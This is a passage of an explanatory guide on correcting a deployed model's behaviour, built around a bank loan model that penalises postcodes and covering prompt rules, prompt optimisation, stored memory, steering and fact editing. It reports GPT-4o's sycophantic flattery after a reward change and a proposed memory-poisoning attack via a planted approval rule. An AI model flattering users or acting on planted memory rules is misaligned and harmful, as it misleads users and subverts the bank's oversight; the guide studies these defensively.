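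The manager might instead ask the model what went wrong and turn its explanation into a rule. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged which answer a 17-year-old had written, then explained their choices after the researchers revealed the truth. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on such explanations. Each session produced only one explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a good diagnosis would have improved the model's next answer.

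### Replies, rules and worked examples

The quickest correction is a reply in the same conversation, such as "The postcode shouldn't count. Please reconsider." The model then answers again, with both its first answer and the objection as input. Anyone who can write to the model can do this. But the next application starts a new conversation, where the reply has no effect unless software stores and retrieves it.

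A rule in the system prompt lasts until somebody removes it. Only the operator, here the bank, can add one. Applicants can't, nor can loan officers who only use the product. A rule needs more careful wording than a reply because a badly worded rule affects every applicant.

Worked examples are sample applications with the right decisions attached. The bank puts them in the prompt, where they last as long as a rule does but take up more of the context window. They give the model a pattern to continue instead of describing what to do. One approved application from the applicant's area would be a poor example, because it could suggest many patterns. Two applications that differ only in postcode and receive the same decision are clearer. The bank should also include a pair of refusals, because approvals alone may suggest that every application should be approved.

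Whether an example helps also depends on the task. *After the Fix* (2026) tested how a record of an earlier attempt at a related task affects an AI agent. In one setting, the agent succeeded on 42 of 100 tasks without a record. The record of a failed attempt lowered this to 23, but a record that included the correction raised it to 67. In another setting, the corrected record didn't help, and the agent had 41 successes with it and 44 without it.

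### Telling a model that it is wrong

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models use nearly ideal feedback. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a second model, which could see the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in view. The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science and trivia.

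Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy of an ideal solver that used all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Detailed comments helped. With them, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options, although they could have found the answer by eliminating the wrong ones.

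Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that remained after ten rounds with the two versions of Claude. On the four tasks they report, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the solver failing to use clear feedback, and most of the rest to problems with the feedback. They could not find out why solvers failed to use clear feedback. A solver's confidence, its likely familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps did not predict which errors would persist, and different models got stuck on different questions. Discarding answers the solver had already tried improved the results but did not eliminate the errors.

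The paper describes the failures as resistance to feedback, but some may reflect a lack of ability. For example, no model got above 20% on multiplication with unfamiliar rules. A clear comment doesn't help much if the model can't carry out the step it describes. The models are also well over a year old, so current ones may do better.

The credit manager's task is easier in one respect, because the manager can simply tell the model to approve the loan. If the model does so, that is weak evidence that it has incorporated the manager's reason. Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which misleading feedback led models into errors, so the loan model might also have changed its decision in response to a bad objection. Their own experiment could not measure this, because the solver reconsidered only wrong answers.

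Models have even more trouble correcting themselves without outside feedback. Jiang and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that doubted whether they could do so at all. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested reasoning models, which often pause to check their steps, by inserting misleading thoughts into their reasoning. An instruction to spot and correct mistakes changed performance by −0.05 to 0.02. Adding "But wait, let me think again" straight after the misleading thought worked better, raising performance by 0.15 to 0.34 for the most damaging kinds. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal performance on those problems.

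*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) suggests why asking a model to recheck its work achieves so little. It examined small frozen models repairing their own code. Showing a model its failed program again gave it no new information and may have kept its next attempt close to the failed one. The useful part of the feedback was the results of running the program on tests.

"Are you sure?" is therefore a poor correction for the loan model. The rerun results at least add information the model did not have about how much the postcode mattered. But unlike a failed test, which shows that a program is wrong, the reruns show only what changed the decision. Somebody at the bank still has to judge that the postcode should not have counted.

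### Rules that apply too widely

A correction can fix one complaint and cause another. In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that it began nearly every response with their name, and OpenAI instructed the model to use names less often. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) says that after GPT-6.2 was released in November, one user went through six conversations without seeing their name, and others reported the same thing. An OpenAI employee said the company had "overcorrected" and was rolling out a fix. An instruction to use names less often doesn't specify how much less, or when a name is still welcome.

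Precise limits can also make a model perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so the line limited it to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final response, with an exception only for final responses where the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing found no problem. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that this line had cut performance by 3%. The company withdrew the line four days after adding it.

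Worked examples carry a similar risk if they all come from cases the model got wrong. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) reports this effect with training rather than prompts. A model had to count the numbers in a list up to a limit, and it falsely believed that a number equal to the limit should be left out. The researchers corrected it only on cases where this belief gave the wrong answer, so every correction amounted to "also count the element equal to the limit". In one run, the model came to answer 88% of those cases correctly, but its score on cases the belief had not affected fell from 37 to 23 out of 50. It now often counted too many numbers. The bank's examples should therefore include applications that the model already handles well.

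A rule is less likely to spread if it states its own scope. "Ignore the applicant's address" is short, but the model might then stop checking whether the address on a payslip matches the one on the form. A better version would be:

> When deciding whether to approve a personal loan, do not count the applicant's postcode, or anything it suggests about their area, for or against them. You may still use the address to check that documents match. Apply the rest of the lending policy as before.

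The first sentence limits the rule to one kind of decision and covers both the postcode and inferences from it. The second names a related task the model should keep doing, and the third discourages the model from treating the rule as a general call for leniency. The model may still not follow the rule, so the manager has to compare its decisions before and after the change, including on cases the rule should not affect.

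### Having a model rewrite the prompt

Writing and testing rules by hand is slow, and a model can do much of the work. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method that improves a prompt by having a language model read about its failures. The weights stay frozen. For the loan model, the loop would run as follows:

1. Divide past applications with known right answers into a feedback set and a validation set.
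2. Run the current prompt on a few applications from the feedback set, and record the model's reasoning, its decisions, their scores and any written comments.
3. Give all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and proposes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few applications. If it scores higher, test it on the validation set and add it to the pool of candidates.
5. Choose a prompt from the pool and repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the one with the best average on the validation set.

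For the choice in step 5, GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. One prompt might handle self-employed applicants best, for instance, and another people with late payments. GEPA picks among these prompts at random, favouring those that do best on more examples. Always revising the best prompt so far tends to get stuck. On four tasks, it improved the average score by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's strategy.

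Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9% and used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA needed about 1,800 to 7,100. Reinforcement learning did better on one task, a mathematics competition. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0% to 65.2%. A leading method that also selects worked examples reached 58.7%, with prompts up to nine times as long as GEPA's.

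A prompt can overfit, meaning that it suits the examples used to develop it but does worse on new ones. On new questions from a test of following instructions, Qwen3 8B scored 36.9% with its original prompt. It scored 28.2% with a prompt chosen for its validation score by a variant of GEPA that merges parts of successful prompts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the variant's poor results with this model to when it merged prompts and how it divided its budget. They also report that scores generally fall less on new questions for prompts made only of instructions than for prompts with examples.

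A correction based on a single complaint has even less to generalise from. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an AI agent revised its playbook, a set of written instructions, after seeing one question it had failed and the correct answer. The revision fixed that question in 14 of 27 cases (52%) and fixed 27% of the agent's other failures. Failures in the same category as that question did not improve detectably more than the rest. The repairs did spread when many of the failures came from a bad rule that the researchers had planted in the playbook. One complaint about a postcode could therefore lead to a rule that helps many applicants, but only if the revision addresses the shared cause of their refusals.

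GEPA also needs right answers, and nobody knows for years whether an applicant would have repaid. If the bank used its officers' past decisions instead, and the officers had also been harder on certain postcodes, the loop would tend to select prompts that reproduced the bias. The manager can read the resulting prompt before using it, but may not spot every fault. Agrawal and colleagues also ran the loop in reverse, to find instructions that made a model worse. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

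### Flattery and goblins

Developers also change system prompts to correct models already in use. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared the two versions in a blog post. The old one included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

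An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old system prompt, but the company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together they probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The new prompt was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but OpenAI does not report how much it helped. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

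In the second case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually found that a reward it had used to train the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Although the reward applied only to that personality, the habit also spread to other responses.

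GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI does not report how well this worked, but it published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. This suggests that the instruction only suppressed the habit. To prevent the habit in later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data.

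A bank that rents its model can't change the training, so a rule like this may have to be its permanent fix. The bank would need to retest the rule whenever it moves to a new version, because an instruction that corrects one model may be unnecessary or harmful in the next. Anthropic now restricts such instructions in Claude Code to the model they are meant for.

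## Correcting a model through stored feedback

A line in the system prompt accompanies every application, even if it matters for only one applicant in a hundred. As the bank corrects more mistakes, the prompt grows, and the model has more chances to apply a rule in the wrong place. External memory avoids this by showing the model only the notes that seem relevant. For the loan model, the cycle would be:

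1. The model refuses an applicant.
2. A loan officer reviews the refusal and decides that the bank should lend.
3. A person or a language model turns the officer's decision into a short lesson, and software saves it.
4. When a similar application arrives, software finds the lesson and adds it to the text that the model receives.

If somebody deletes the note, the old behaviour will probably return.

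### From clarifications to playbooks

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), an early system of this kind, gave GPT-3 a memory of users' clarifications. GPT-3 tended to misread questions such as "What word is similar to good?" and answer "wood", which sounds similar. The model had to state its interpretation of each question, so a user could spot a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. Software saved the user's clarification with the question and attached it to similar questions later.

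With simulated users, the share of vocabulary questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Filling every prompt with the most recent clarifications, relevant or not, raised it to only 80% and cost about three times as much. The two approaches did about equally well on a second task, unscrambling words.

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that stored corrected facts instead. TeachMe showed users the beliefs its answer followed from, such as "a magnet can attract copper", and they could mark one as false or add a missing fact. Eight people from the researchers' own institute spent about 19 minutes each correcting its answers to five questions. Its score on 26 related questions then rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had chosen questions that TeachMe found hard, so it had plenty of room to improve.

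More recent systems store model-written advice on how to do a task. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent carries out tasks on websites, and a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. The model then writes up to three lessons from the attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. These lessons raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 684 web tasks from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

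Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, keep lessons in a playbook of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful. A language model proposes new entries, but ordinary software adds them, so no model rewrites the whole playbook. On two sets of finance questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 69.1% without a playbook and 81.9% with one. With a prompt from GEPA, which has a model rewrite the prompt, it reached 72.5%.

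### An experiment with 97 banking tasks

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested the cycle in conditions close to the bank's. An agent dealt with customers, played by another language model, and had to find the right procedure in about 700 policy documents. It succeeded if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. The agent worked through 97 tasks in four rounds, attempting every task once per round.

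The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent could search the policy documents but had no memory. In the second, it learned only whether each attempt had passed or failed, and wrote its own lesson. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. They used two frozen models, the open-weight Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, but left out the pass-or-fail condition for Claude because of the cost.

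| Model | Feedback | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 0.064 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Pass or fail | 0.103 | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Full correction | 0.170 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 0.248 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Full correction | 0.397 | 62 |

For Mistral Large, pass-or-fail feedback raised the success rate to 1.6 times the rate without memory, and full corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gains came after the first round, as one would expect if the memory caused them. In that round, the agent solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks under the three conditions. By the fourth, it solved 14 with pass-or-fail feedback and 23 with full corrections, but had not improved without memory.

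Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with full corrections, and five with pass-or-fail feedback. The figure of 22 slightly overstates what the memory achieved. The agent solved three of the 22 in the first round, before it could have stored a lesson about them. It solved 13 of the 22 only once in four attempts, though six of those successes came in the last round and so could not be repeated.

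### How the agent wrote its rules

When the agent failed and received a full correction, it had to write one rule in the form "WHEN this situation arises, THEN take this action". The WHEN part named the customer's goal and whatever distinguished the case from similar ones. The THEN part copied product names, amounts and other important details word for word, and software rejected any rule that left one out. When the agent knew only that it had failed, it did not know what would have worked, so it wrote a warning in the form "WHEN this situation arises, do NOT take this action".

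The agent could write to the memory only after the conversation had ended and the feedback had arrived. The software discarded anything the agent tried to save earlier. Without this restriction, the agent could have stored a confident mistake and relied on it in later conversations.

The rules also worked for a different model. Mistral Large had a success rate of 0.289 when it could read Claude's rules but not add to them, compared with 0.170 when it used its own. Claude improved from 0.248 to 0.314 with Mistral's rules. A bank that rents its model could therefore keep its corrections when the provider withdraws a version.

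The results call for caution because the researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once. The feedback was also free of errors because a program compared the database with the known right answer, a check that banks rarely have.

Most importantly, the agent met the same 97 tasks again in every round. Tablan and colleagues deny that it simply stored the answers, pointing out that each conversation was different and that the rules helped another model. The first point is fair, but the second is weak evidence, because the right answer to a task would help any model that attempted the same task. Their results also suggest that the rules did not help with new tasks. The agent did about as well in the first round as it did without memory, even though by the end of that round the memory contained lessons from nearly all the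 other tasks. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task depended on its own rule. The experiment therefore shows that stored corrections can fix a recurring case, but it does not show that they help with related cases.

### What to store

Suppose the officer overturns the refusal because the applicant can afford the loan and one late payment is not a serious concern. The stored rule could be:

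> WHEN a personal-loan applicant can afford the repayments under the lending policy and has no more than one late payment on record, THEN approve the loan, unless the policy gives another reason to refuse.

The rule leaves out job length because the reruns showed no clear effect from it. It also leaves out the postcode, because a rule that began "WHEN the applicant lives at this postcode" would help only the applicant's neighbours and make the postcode count in their favour. The applicant's name and other personal details should also stay out, since the software will show the note to the model when assessing other applicants. Madaan and colleagues warn that stored feedback can leak such information.

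The software should save details for the staff with the rule, such as who approved it, when, and which refusal led to it. The model doesn't need these details.

The instruction to ignore postcodes belongs in the system prompt rather than in memory, because every application has a postcode and the fault could return whenever the software failed to find the note. Memory is better suited to a rule like this one, which concerns one type of applicant.

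### Finding the right note

A correction has no effect if the search misses it. An analysis covered 50 questions that TeachMe still got wrong after simulated users had taught it. For 27 of them, the memory contained the relevant fact but the search had not returned it. For another 12, the fact was missing from the memory. The search had worked and something else went wrong for only 11.

TeachMe searched for words that the question and the stored fact had in common. Many newer systems, including ReasoningBank, compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If a and b are the embeddings of two texts,

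similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A similarity of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

This works well when the notes differ clearly. Zahn and Chana (2026) found in *Facts as First-Class Objects* that the method supplied the right fact every time from a collection of up to 10,000 invented facts about drugs. When they tried it on groups of four nearly identical documents that gave different values, the right document came first only 20% of the time, no better than chance. Matching key terms exactly, in addition to comparing embeddings, raised this to 100%.

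The bank's notes could easily be this similar. Two might differ only in whether a payment was ten or ninety days late. But an application form has separate fields for such facts, so software can select notes by loan type and payment record before comparing their wording.

Returning more notes makes the search less likely to miss the right one, but irrelevant notes can do harm. On ReasoningBank's shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from the most similar earlier task, and 44.4% with lessons from the four most similar. TeachMe originally answered correctly that salmon use gills to breathe in water, but it changed its answer to penguins after the search returned the irrelevant fact "Animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate".

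The bank also has to decide what triggers a search. In the banking experiment, the agent received a reminder to search its memory but chose when to search and what to look for. ReasoningBank's software searches before every task. Automatic search seems safer for loans, because a model that doesn't detect its mistake is unlikely to look for a correction.

### Who may write to the memory

A model learns the wrong lessons when its feedback is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 update its playbook while it labelled terms in financial documents. Its accuracy was 70.7% without a playbook. With one, accuracy rose to 76.7% when the model could see the right answers after labelling, but fell to 67.3% when it couldn't.

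ReasoningBank was less affected by errors. The model that judged the agent's attempts was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. The agent's success rate hardly changed when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. But a judge can often tell from a web page whether the agent did what the user asked. Nothing in a loan application shows whether the decision was right, so the bank's situation is closer to the case of the financial documents, and the bank should not let the model grade its own decisions.

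Somebody might also plant a harmful lesson on purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling a model to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. The playbook's accuracy on the financial documents was 78.3% without sabotage, 76.1% with a harmful lesson at every fifth step, and 66.7% with one at every step.

This is reassuring about scattered bad advice, but less so about a targeted attack. A rule such as "WHEN the application comes from this broker, THEN approve" would affect few decisions and barely change the average. Applicants and brokers should therefore not be able to write to the memory. Their complaints can prompt a review, and the bank can store a rule once an officer has confirmed it. Officers can be biased too, so a second person should approve each rule. If the bank records the source of every rule, it can remove all the rules that came from an unreliable source.

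### Rules that contradict each other

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues expected contradictions to appear as a memory grows, because users disagree, change their minds or are thinking of different situations. At the bank, one officer might approve an applicant with a single late payment and another might refuse a very similar applicant. If the software returned both lessons, the model might follow one of them in one run and the other in the next.

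In Tablan and colleagues' procedure, if a new correction contradicted a stored rule for a similar situation, the agent combined the two into one rule with two branches. It had to copy both actions unchanged and base each branch on something a future agent could observe. For the loans, the result might be "IF the payment was less than 30 days late, THEN approve; IF it was later than that, THEN refuse".

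This works if the two cases really differ. If the officers simply disagree, a model that has to write two branches may base them on an irrelevant difference between the applicants, such as their occupations. The credit manager should instead decide which officer is right and delete the other officer's rule.

### Summarising and deleting

A model's context window can also fill up during a long session. The usual remedy is to have a model summarise the earlier text, but the summary can leave out corrections. Zahn and Chana gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 facts, had it condense the list to about a thirty-seventh of its length, and then tested it on 20 of them. It could no longer answer 60% of the questions, though it said so each time instead of inventing an answer.

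The loss of instructions was harder to notice. In another test, a long conversation about a software project included 20 unusual requirements, such as seven retries instead of the normal three. After one round of summarising, 91% of the requirements were intact, but after three rounds, 46% were. The model used the usual defaults in place of the lost requirements and showed no sign of doubt. A loan model that lost a correction this way would return to its old decisions, and its answers would not reveal the change.

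In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in lessons from a model's earlier programming mistakes. A small model correctly answered 93.0% of questions about these lessons with the full conversation in view, 36.3% after three rounds of summarising and new work, and 9.1% with no record. They recommend training the lessons into additional weights every night, which raised the score to 74.6%. A bank with a frozen model can keep the lessons outside the conversation instead.

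*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested that approach with ten facts that a programming agent saw only once. When the agent had no separate memory, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten only because the facts had accidentally resurfaced. When the agent had a memory, 85 of 138 summaries still dropped every fact, but this loss mattered much less because software kept resupplying the facts from the store.

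Feedback kept in a separate store can still be lost if a model rewrites the store. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model cut an agent's memory from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single update. The agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no memory. Adding and editing entries one at a time avoids this loss.

The bank will still have to remove some rules. ReasoningBank never deletes anything, which is simple but leaves outdated advice in place. The playbook software merges entries with nearly the same meaning and removes less useful ones when the playbook reaches a size limit. Raising that limit from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens barely changed accuracy on the financial documents. But the bank shouldn't delete a rule just because the model seldom needs it, since a rule about an unusual type of applicant may be the only thing protecting those applicants.

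It would be better to review each rule on a set date and whenever the lending policy or the model changes. If the policy no longer supports a rule, the manager should delete it. To check whether a new model still needs a rule, the manager can run the original application 100 times without the note. If the model still refuses the application about 88 times, the rule should stay.

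## Correcting a model by changing its internal activity or single facts

Even when the loan model receives a stored note, its decision may not change, because the note is only more text for the model to process. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can also alter the model's activations while it runs, switch to a model that decides from a list of readable concepts, or make a small calculated change to the weights.

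### The arithmetic of steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv. To find v for the postcode, the credit manager could take a few hundred past applications from areas that the model treats harshly, and copy each one with a postcode from an area it treats well. The manager then runs the model on both sets and averages the activations at that layer. The direction is

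v = average for the favoured postcodes − average for the disfavoured postcodes

To see what the strength α does, suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the disfavoured average is (5, 2) and the favoured average is (1, 3), then v is (−4, 1). Suppose the later layers refuse an applicant whenever the first number is larger than the second. Each unit of strength then lowers the first number minus the second by 5.

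| Applicant | Activations | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can repay, disfavoured postcode | (5, 3) | 2, refuse | −0.5, approve | −8, approve |
| Cannot repay, disfavoured postcode | (5, −1) | 6, refuse | 3.5, refuse | −4, approve |
| Cannot repay, favoured postcode | (1, 0) | 1, refuse | −1.5, approve | −9, approve |

A strength of 0.5 corrects the first decision but wrongly gives the third applicant a loan, though the postcode had not harmed that decision. No strength corrects the first without this error, because the first applicant needs more than 0.4 and the third gets a loan at anything above 0.2. At a strength of 2, the model approves everybody. At 20, the first applicant's activations become (−75, 23), far from anything the later layers processed in training. A real model pushed that far tends to produce off-topic answers or nonsense.

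### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make a model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions, and there were 500 concepts. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

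3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

or 0 if any of the three was 0. An answer that dwells on the concept and ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

Prompting averaged 0.894, and three kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. The best steering method, which learns its direction by training, scored 0.543. Difference in means, the method in the loan example, scored 0.239, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept. Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Difference in means was still one of the best methods for *detecting* whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that is good for reading a model can evidently be poor for changing it.

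Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply difference in means to character traits. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy, an automated procedure writes questions and instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. It collects the model's answers under both kinds of instruction, then subtracts the average activation for the discouraging instructions from the average for the encouraging ones to get the vector. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests subtraction as a remedy for unwanted traits that a model picked up in fine-tuning.

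*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reran the persona vectors code on three small models and three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). It compared methods at equal coherence, so that no method could score higher by making the text less coherent. The vectors scored 29 to 35 out of 100 for expressing the trait, depending on the model, and prompting scored 72 to 96. These figures are for adding traits, so they don't show how well subtraction works.

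They also found a likely reason for the gap. An instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their own method calculates the strength at each token from the activations there:

h becomes h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations resemble those of a model given an instruction. Applied at every layer, the method beat prompting on *AxBench* by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one.

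That seemed to overturn the 2025 result, but the *AxBench* score covers few side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured mathematics, general knowledge, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. On the smaller model, in one set of English tests, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered relevance by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. When the questions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, steering still worked, but the loss of relevance grew to 0.58, compared with 0.20 for prompting.

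Sparse autoencoders have also done better in later work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them to tags people had put on forum posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Some sets of features did about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. They describe steering with features as *controlled* damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

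The bank can combine prompting with steering. In tests by Heyman and Vandeputte, Gemma-2-9B followed formatting instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone and 93.1% with a prompt and steering. Its answers with both were about as coherent as with the prompt alone.

### Taking a factor out of a decision

Most of these tests use steering to add something to an answer, but the credit manager wants to keep something out of a decision. The evidence for that use is more encouraging. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examined how models chose job applicants to interview. Simple instructions against bias had worked in bare test cases but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between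 racial or gender groups. Altering the activations along directions for race and gender reduced the difference to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance.

The technique is called affine concept editing. Instead of adding the same amount to every activation, it moves each one to a fixed, neutral position along the direction:

h becomes h + [(m − h·v) ÷ (v·v)] × v

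Here h·v measures where the activation lies along v, and m is the neutral position, which can be midway between the two groups. In the loan example, the midpoint of the two averages is (3, 2.5), so m is −9.5. The applicant at (5, 3) and the same applicant with a favoured postcode, at (1, 4), both move to about (3.2, 3.4), and the model approves both. The two applicants who cannot repay also end up in one place, at about (2.3, −0.3), and the model refuses both, so its decisions still depend on the ability to repay but no longer on the postcode.

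The example assumes that a postcode shifts every application by exactly v, but real models are less consistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well on average, but the similarity between pairs ranged from 0.07, which means nearly unrelated directions, to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction. The effect of each vector also varied widely from one input to the next. A postcode may be harder to capture than gender, since the model may represent each of the postcode's associations separately.

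A direction can also stop working later. Barez and colleagues warn that when the inputs change, steering fails without raising an error. If the bank started lending to small businesses, a direction built from personal loans might have no effect or a different one.

### Deciding from readable concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a short list of concepts that people can understand, then computes its decision from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced models under this name in 2020 for tasks such as grading arthritis from knee X-rays. A doctor who disagrees with one of the predicted concepts, such as the presence of bone spurs, can correct it, and the model recomputes the grade. Researchers have since built similar layers into language models.

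A loan model of this kind might score each concept from 0 to 1 and approve an applicant if the following total is above zero:

3 × affordable + 1 × steady work − 2 × payment problems − 1.5

With scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the total is −0.4 and the model refuses the loan. If the loan officer learns that the late payment was the bank's error and sets payment problems to 0, the total rises to 0.8 and the model approves the loan. The officer can see exactly how much that concept mattered, which a model's explanation of its own decision doesn't guarantee.

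The postcode can still affect the decision even though the formula has no term for it, because the network that scores "steady work" reads the whole application and might give lower scores to people from certain areas. The officer would see the 0.2 but not the reason for it. The manager would still have to rerun applications with other postcodes, this time comparing the concept scores as well as the decisions.

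The design also limits what the model can take into account. If seasonal income matters and no concept covers it, the model will misjudge people with seasonal jobs. A longer list of concepts reduces such errors but takes more labelling and is harder to check. Overruling a concept corrects only one application. To correct later ones, the bank has to change the formula or retrain the part that scores the concept.

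### Rewriting a single fact

Some errors come from a wrong fact stored in the weights. Researchers use fact editing to try to replace it without retraining the model. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known method from 2022, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Researchers first add noise to the input so that the model no longer produces the wrong answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. They assume the fact is stored in the layer that does most to bring the answer back, and they calculate a change to one table of weights in that layer.

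If W is that table and x is the layer's input, the output changes from Wx to

Wx + (a·x) × u

The list u is the correction, and a·x measures how closely the input matches the fact being edited. An input gets the full correction when a·x is 1 and none when it is 0. An unrelated input with a value of 0.3 gets 30% of a correction meant for something else. The edit takes little computation and no training run on a large set of examples, but it produces a different model, which needs new safety checks.

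Studies of model-editing methods had reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used these methods to correct answers that models had actually got wrong, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average.

The questions were somewhat harder than in earlier benchmarks, but most of the fall came from the way those benchmarks scored answers. Testers gave the model the correct preceding tokens as it answered, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut its answer to the length of the correct one. An edited model that wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" would pass if testers scored only "April 1st". In one comparison on Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate was 95.4% with answers cut to length and 47.8% when the model stopped on its own.

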